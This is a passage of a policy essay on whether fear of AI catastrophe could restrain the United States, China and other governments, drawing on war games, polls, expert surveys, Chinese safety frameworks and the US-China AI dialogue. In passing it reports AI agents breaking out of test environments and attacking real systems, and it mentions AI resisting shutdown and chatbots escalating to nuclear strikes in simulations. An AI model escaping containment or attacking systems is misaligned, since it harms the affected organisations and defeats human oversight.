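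Even the players who wanted to work with China were deciding how to contain an AI system that was already loose, not whether to build one. They asked for faster analysis of AI models, stronger infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. These measures would make an accident easier to survive, and a government could adopt them all without slowing its AI development.

Players reacted to the threat of terrorism in a similar way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities proposed after a scenario about the misuse of AI in biology, including better monitoring of how the technology spreads, earlier detection of disease outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

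War-game players also found no easy answer when the harms at home were less extreme. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Players feared that adopting AI quickly enough to keep up with China would make the United States less stable, and that the country would lose economic and political ground if it slowed down.

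### What made players hold back

The evidence is strongest for the effect of belief in the danger. In Two Moonshots, the players who feared for humanity were the ones willing to give something up. Robot Insurgency suggests that an accident can create that belief, though its players had the advantage of knowing for certain, from a briefing, what had happened.

Verification seems to matter mostly because agreements fail without it. Intelligence Rising's designers think the best outcomes come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then signing agreements with strong verification and enforcement. This would be hard for governments that may have only months to act.

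Little evidence suggests that a large lead makes players careful, although the formal models predict that it should. By the second half of Two Moonshots, the United States may already have won, but Predd and colleagues link the players' restraint to their worries about safety and do not mention the lead. A proper test of the prediction would require running the same game many times with leads of different sizes.

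RAND has also begun to play a game called Breakwater, which is relevant to the threats of sabotage that MAIM relies on. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the game is meant to show when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect that choice. RAND treats its findings from the early games as observations and hypotheses.

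### The limits of games

According to figures from Smith and colleagues, only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former American officials, and seven of those had served at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts, who made up 11 of the 12 players in one session. Some of the former officials had held the jobs they were playing, which makes their reactions more credible, but none of them had to please a president or risk losing an election.

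A bigger problem for the exposure argument is that everyone in these two scenarios plays an American. RAND's designers write China's moves in advance, so the games can't show whether Chinese leaders would hold back. In Intelligence Rising, a volunteer does play China, but knows little about what the Politburo fears.

War game designers also tell players things that a real government might not believe. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency, and in the second half the players learn as a fact that AI agents are acting on their own. Real leaders would have to be persuaded of this, perhaps by advisers who disagreed with each other. Because players risk nothing, they can also be bolder or nobler than they would be in office.

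Researchers can replay a war game far more often with AI models as the players, but the results so far conflict. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on tests in which chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often escalated, usually to nuclear strikes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and were surprised when the two sides avoided war. Such tests certainly don't show what human leaders fear, and Semafor notes that the chatbots faced extreme scenarios and that the findings don't carry over to the real world.

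### What Americans say they fear

Opinion polls reach far more people than games do, though most of those people have no part in the decision. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Tegmark, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines two different opinions, since people who want to wait for proof of safety might be satisfied if their own government announced that it had the proof.

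In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Of the respondents, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Some may have been thinking about their personal data rather than catastrophe. Most also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but Gallup did not ask them to choose between that lead and the rules.

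People can fear AI without fearing extinction. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. When Pew asked those who saw a high risk to society to explain why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. YouGov asked Americans directly about extinction that same month, and 43% said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. A direct question can bring out a worry that people seldom think about otherwise.

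These polls predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026, so they may understate how worried Americans are now. In August 2023, YouGov polled about 1,000 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation. Already, 72% wanted to slow AI down, and 8% wanted to speed it up. Companies have since released far more capable models.

### Chinese opinion

In surveys, people in China express much more favorable views of AI than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In late 2025, the public relations firm Edelman found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

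Both surveys have problems as evidence about catastrophe. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Some people may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. More importantly, neither question is about losing control of AI, and a person can like a translation app but still fear superintelligence. The figures do suggest that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to restrain AI than American leaders do.

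### What experts expect

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those they contacted. Different groups saw different versions of the question.

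| What respondents had to estimate | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes such an outcome | 5% | 16% |
| The chance that it does so within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The chance that it does so because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The last event in the table is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, apparently because mentioning a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. The averages are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use in their model is close to these averages but up to three times the medians.

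Other forecasters are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts debate "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. This weakens the exposure argument, because a leader who wants to go ahead can find well-qualified people who say the risk is tiny.

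Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable systems will tend to resist being switched off. Officials are probably even less familiar with it, since they have less time to study the subject.

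### Why public fear may not become policy

Even a democratic government may not do what a frightened public wants. In the early 1980s, polls regularly found that more than 70% of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. President Ronald Reagan continued his military build-up and won re-election easily in 1984. The movement probably encouraged him to negotiate, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but he never accepted the freeze.

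Voters who want AI to slow down may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration, while AI companies care a great deal about AI policy and can pay for lobbyists. A government may also decide that public fear of AI is the problem. In seven RAND games played between June 2025 and April 2026, China stirred up American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* concludes that public trust in AI is a matter of national security. It recommends, among other things, that AI companies make credible safety commitments, which would address the public's concern. But an administration that wanted to press ahead could use the same reasoning to dismiss its critics as victims of foreign propaganda.

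Where people can't vote leaders out, they rely on protest or on persuading officials privately. Public anger can still matter. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. But those protests came after months of daily disruption, whereas a dangerous AI model in a guarded data centre doesn't affect anyone's life until something goes wrong. A government that controls the news can also keep most people from learning that the model exists.

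## What governments say about the danger

Polls record what citizens fear, but official statements come from people much closer to the decision whether to build a dangerous model. These statements are weak evidence of a government's resolve, but their audience matters. Statements to foreigners may be diplomacy, while guidance to a government's own officials is more likely to reflect what it thinks.

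### Declarations for the world

In November 2023, the United States, China, India, 25 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They warned that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts misuse and loss of control among the dangers that the signatories acknowledged.

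But the declaration did not require anyone to stop anything, and governments seem to sign or refuse such texts for reasons that have little to do with how much they fear AI. In 2024 China did not sign the governments' statement at a follow-up summit in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges. At the next summit, in Paris in 2025, China signed the statement, and this time the United States and Britain refused. China's and Britain's fear of AI probably had not changed much in the nine months between the summits.

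Siddiqui and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving international declarations out of their comparison of 44 American and Chinese documents, to see what each side wrote for readers at home. They found at least moderate agreement on every major risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and many came from companies, so the finding is limited evidence of what the two governments think now. The strong agreement was on matters such as whether a system is reliable and whether users can find out how it works, which a government can care about while still wanting to build superintelligence.

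### China's safety frameworks

The plainest Chinese warnings about loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework series. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guides the drafting. The first version, from September 2024, said it could not rule out a future AI that would gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

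The second version came a year later. Its drafters supposed that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and they added "preventing loss of control" to their principles. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained this principle as a guard against threats to human survival. Such a catastrophe would reach China too. So the first two premises of the exposure argument, that a model could cause a catastrophe and that the harm would reach its maker, appear as possibilities in guidance from a Chinese regulator.

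Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that a standards body and the national computer emergency centre published the second version, with help from leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer think its main readers are Chinese. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and the first version had already led to new technical standards in China. The drafters also published an official English translation, so they did have foreigners in mind, but a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to base standards for its own companies on the text.

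The second version also covers terrorism. Its drafters feared that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and asked developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. They also warned that flaws in an open-weight model could spread to everything people build on it, and that open weights would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of open-weight risks, but they find its only remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. If the drafters had thought that a published model could help start a pandemic, they would presumably have considered whether to publish it at all.

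To guard against loss of control, the document recommends that humans keep the final decision and that developers install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These remedies are hard to reconcile with the danger it describes, because a one-click control would not stop a system that had copied itself to other machines. The document seems to treat loss of control as serious enough to plan for, but to assume that the plan would work. A government that holds this view has a reason to be careful with the technology, but not to go without it.

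"Cannot rule out" is also a weak phrase. It could mean a chance of one in three or one in a million, and in the formal models that difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to race.

The Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said it updated the classification of AI risks and made recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His description was too general to show whether the government had changed its view of loss of control or of open-weight releases.

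Other Chinese officials have begun to treat loss of control as a practical problem. In May 2026 three agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

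### What the security ministry fears

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. His second worry was cyberattacks, partly because they would make personal data easier to steal. He did not mention human extinction. CNA reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

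These fears are mostly about what other people might do to China with AI. They give Chen a reason to restrict who can use such models inside China and to keep foreign ones out, but they give China little reason to go without its own. If American models can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, Chinese defenders will want models that are at least as good.

Fu Xiaoqiang is president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's security ministry. In November 2026 he wrote about AI on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he worried about deepfakes, manipulation and technology that advances faster than institutions. In response, he proposed using more AI, in a national network that would monitor threats in technology, cyberspace, finance and biology in real time.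 He also thought that rivalry over security was shifting from a contest of equipment to a contest of algorithms, which would give a country a reason to compete in AI.

Chen is a minister whose job is to catch spies and protect the regime, so he would probably emphasise hostile foreigners and unrest whatever he thought about superintelligence. His silence on extinction is therefore weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

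China's leaders could dread losing control of AI because they fear instability, even if they don't believe AI could cause human extinction. They have spent decades making sure that no rival centre of power appears in China, and Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party rule.

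But a ruler's fear of losing power also makes an obedient AI more attractive, since it could help him censor and watch people and predict what they will do. In terms of the formal models, this fear raises both his loss from a catastrophe and the value of winning. Which effect is larger probably depends on how confident he is that the system will obey.

### Suspicion of American warnings

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to moderate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Chinese state media attributed the call to rivalry with China rather than fear of AI. An editorial in China Daily, a government newspaper for foreign readers, called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global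 Times, a nationalist Communist Party tabloid, described it as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.

Speaking for the foreign ministry on September 14, Guo condemned "fearmongering". The next day he said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The remarks are compatible because he was objecting to American motives, not to the idea that AI could be dangerous. Even Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

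The suspicion has some basis, because a mutual pause tends to favour whoever is ahead, as it does in the model of Roussel and colleagues. A trailing state could believe that the warnings were sincere and still see the proposal as a way to keep it behind.

American leaders have the same suspicion about China. On the day China Daily published its editorial, Trump wrote that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. So each country's public heard that restraint would help the other side. This is a serious obstacle to resolving a trust dilemma, because a state can rely on its rival's fear only if it believes that fear is real.

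The argument came up again in late November, after a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. If that prediction were right, Americans would have less reason to fear that slowing down would hand China the lead. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* dismissed the prediction as fiction and described Chinese development as fast, steady and safe. The Global Times article appeared in English in a state newspaper, so it shows how the government wants foreigners to see China. Officials planning a clampdown would probably want the same article published until they acted.

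### What Party publications tell Chinese readers

Publications for readers in China have treated loss of control over AI as a respectable subject. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi about why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

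After the attack on Hugging Face, the website of Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, published a blunter commentary. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?), Zhong Yan (2026) began by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong explained that even an AI without malice could combine hundreds of small steps into something its designers never imagined. The commentary included Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real.

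Zhong accepted nearly all of the danger but rejected the conclusion some Western writers draw from it, that people should refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong wanted to govern AI faster while continuing to develop and use it. Zhong blamed the accident on America's market-led approach and its low concern for safety. A Party reader could finish the commentary convinced that AI might escape human control and that this was mainly an American problem.

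If Chinese leaders think that careless companies cause loss of control, they can fear other countries' models and trust their own. That belief would damage the exposure argument in a way that simple disbelief would not. However, a commentary on the journal's website carries less weight than an article in the journal, and neither is a decision by the leadership.

Qiushi also publishes articles with a very different emphasis. *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026) is a notice that promotes an article by the scholar Chen Kaihua on how AI is changing scientific research. It presents that change as a contest among the major powers and raises the question of how China can overtake its rivals in an "asymmetric" way.

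### How specialists read these statements

Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. In CNA's reading, Chinese policymakers consider AI powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state oversight to contain it.

Sheehan and Singer are more guarded. In October 2025, they judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions. They noted that control of political content had driven most of China's binding AI rules, and expected that to continue. Yet they thought the growing technical detail might mean that the government was starting to take seriously safety language that had mostly been symbolic. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the change more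 significant, and counts the attention to existential risks among the most important updates in the second framework.

Thorbecke expects the Chinese government to reject any pause that Washington demanded, but to work with other countries on threats that both sides already recognise. NIPP, the American think tank, instead sees China as trying to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. That view fits some of what Chinese diplomats say abroad, but it fits the frameworks less well, because they are addressed mainly to Chinese developers and officials, who would be the first to slow down.

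Xi's statements can support several of these readings. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must be "always under human control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to make use of open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". In September he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He would probably be less enthusiastic about open-source AI if his main fear were that terrorists might download a dangerous model. He may think that current open-weight models are harmless enough, or he may value the influence they bring more than he fears misuse.

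### Trump's change of tone

American statements about the danger have changed with each president. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that treated AI as a source of substantial risks and called for tests before deployment. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Both men had access to much the same experts, so the difference seems mostly political.

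Trump at first went further than Vance. On September 14, 2026, he compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and blamed left-wing Democrats for them. He wrote the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" On September 24, the day he hosted Xi at the White House, he said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the same summit.

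Two days later Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that America led China by at least a year, perhaps two, and so had no reason to open its work to the Chinese. In the formal models, a large lead is a reason for care, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He did not say that he feared losing control, and someone without that fear would simply want to protect the lead.

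By November Trump sounded less certain. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that governments had to be careful. He also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Yet he said in a Fox News report that day that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", explaining that superintelligence, his preferred name for all AI, "may be too super".

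These remarks contradict each other less than they appear to. Trump consistently rejects rules that an international body might impose on him, but he likes personal deals with powerful leaders. He gave no details about what the guardrails would restrict. He might have meant limits on the models themselves, or only an agreement to call each other after an accident.

He also had reasons unrelated to extinction to change his tone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) cites growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. If the outages influenced him, that would fit the exposure argument, since the harm was in his own country. But in the same press conference he promised to keep pushing for more American data centres.

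Politicians outside the administration can be much bolder. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, one of the three Americans who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves.

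### The American–Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

China and the United States began a formal dialogue on AI in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges, which were part of trade consultations, as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that the talks took place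 even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Their governments' written records nearly match on these points, although the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". In the Chinese record, Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

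After they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the two accounts had much less in common.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a call to prevent misuse together | The same channel and dialogue, under the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi says both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control | Both presidents agree that humans must take part in major military decisions; Trump promises "joint guardrails" |

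The Chinese version comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes at some length. It records Xi's proposals but not which of them Trump accepted. The American version comes from Bessent's interview with the television channel CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both versions. VOA points out that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding, so either government could later deny it or define it as it liked.

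Even a firm version of that understanding would not restrict what either country builds. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories should keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The understanding might not restrict much on the battlefield either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. Without clear limits, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends, which would leave the humans involved with little influence over the decision.

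The incident channel is more useful as evidence, because it concerns accidents that would embarrass whoever reported them. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. RAND's players were also unsure whom to blame in Robot Insurgency.

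The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would like the two governments to name the responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification. He includes loss of control over AI agents among the shared risks, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

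Bessent also hoped that the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release. Such comparisons might eventually help with verification, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chan suggests that Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the talks could become harder as China catches up, even though they would matter more then.

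UDN reports that the two governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round. Whether it went ahead on that date is unclear.

### Russia, India, the European Union and Britain

Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he also warned of threats that were hard to predict. In 2023 he said that banning AI was impossible because others would continue and Russia would fall behind. The formal models predict this answer from a leader who is sure his rivals will not stop. When Putin, Trump and Xi met in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

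India signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its government's 2025 AI guidelines list loss of control as a risk. The same guidelines make "innovation over restraint" a principle. India has no company at the frontier of AI, so its leaders can accept that losing control would be dangerous without having to decide whether to stop anyone from building a model that poses that risk.

European leaders have spoken more openly about extinction. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2025 code of practice for companies that sell advanced models in the European Union lists four specific dangers they should assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. Such rules mostly affect American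 and Chinese developers, so von der Leyen was asking Europe to give up less than an American president saying the same would ask of the United States.

Government warnings about AI can fade quickly, as they did in Britain. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people should not lose sleep over it. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute still studies whether models could escape human control.

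## What China funds, permits and restricts

Chinese regulators have warned that AI might escape human control, but the government's funding and restrictions suggest that China's leaders mainly want AI used in factories and offices. They have let companies aim for superintelligence, and until late 2026 they did little to stop companies from publishing their models.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

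Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that the idea of a race between the US and China to build superintelligence comes mostly from Americans. He found little sign that China's leaders were seeking a decisive advantage from AGI, and he warned that if Americans acted as though they were in a race, they could prompt China to start racing too.

The Chinese state's plans largely support him. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, farming, health care, schools and public services, and sets no target date for AGI. The government's efforts to slow AI down also focus on applications. On October 24, 2026, it told provinces to be "steady and cautious" about bringing AI into industries that employ many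 people, and to assess the risk to jobs before approving some projects, as Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

China's AI spending is harder to interpret because much of it presumably buys data centres and chips, which could run hospital software or train a superintelligence. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Bank of America estimated total Chinese investment in AI that year at 600 to 700 billion yuan, more than half of it from government.

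Other evidence counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, a word that can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". The city of Beijing published measures to promote it a month later. Company leaders have been much less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and then improves itself until it surpasses them. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both discussed models that teach themselves. In September Alibaba announced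 plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Companies, too, can talk about superintelligence without committing to build it. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it benefits when investors and customers believe that AI will need a lot of it. At the January conference Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20% or less. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who see China winning the race often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

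Chinese developers also have too few chips. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations by October 2026. The shortage makes it hard to tell whether fear has kept the government from starting its own superintelligence project, or whether the government would rather use scarce chips for something else.

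Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim seems about right for the government but too favorable to the companies. But the exposure argument depends on more than the government not racing. Alibaba announced its roadmap in public, and Chinese officials could have told it to stop, but there is no sign that they did. If the government thought superintelligence might destroy it, it would probably not let a company decide whether to pursue it.

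### Why Beijing has allowed open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights poses the hardest problem for a government worried about misuse, because the government cannot take them back. China's leading developers have still published the weights of most of their best models. In the year to November 2025, new Chinese open models accounted for 17% of worldwide downloads and American ones for 15.8%, according to a study that TASS's *FT* describes.

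In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, gives several reasons why open-weight models suit the Chinese government. They put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. A company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' high prices, which may please a government that resents American limits on chip sales.

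Webster infers that the government did not see models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because it could have stopped their release. That inference is fair, but officials may have decided this without knowing much about what the models could do.

American and British government testers found in summer 2026 that leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at cyber attacks, the best-studied danger. They also found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, made by the start-up Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the same model broke out of its environment during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had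 used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

The gap may be closing. According to Colville, Moonshot produced a model in November that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 only about five months earlier, though a single benchmark can mislead.

### Do officials fear misuse at home?

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will clamp down on downloadable models out of fear that dissidents would use them against it. To get online in China and reach large numbers of people, a user has to pass several identity checks under constant surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used AI to organise opposition. Chinese developers also train political limits into the weights. An expert could remove these limits, but running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions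 of dollars' worth of equipment.

Webster formed this hypothesis partly from conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. It seems convincing for political protest, because a protest has to reach an audience. It is much less convincing for the catastrophes that the exposure argument is about. Someone trying to make a pathogen doesn't need to post anything, and a criminal abroad who attacks a Chinese hospital never has to go through a Chinese identity check. Surveillance would also do little against a model that escaped its operators. If officials feel safe because they control the network, they may be underestimating dangers that their controls don't address.

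A second explanation is that Beijing will put up with openness until the danger becomes concrete. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argues that the government wants Chinese companies and partner countries to adopt AI widely, and that it can impose controls later, whereas lost users and lost time are hard to recover. But another reader points out that a government can only keep a model from spreading after training ends and before the developer uploads the weights.

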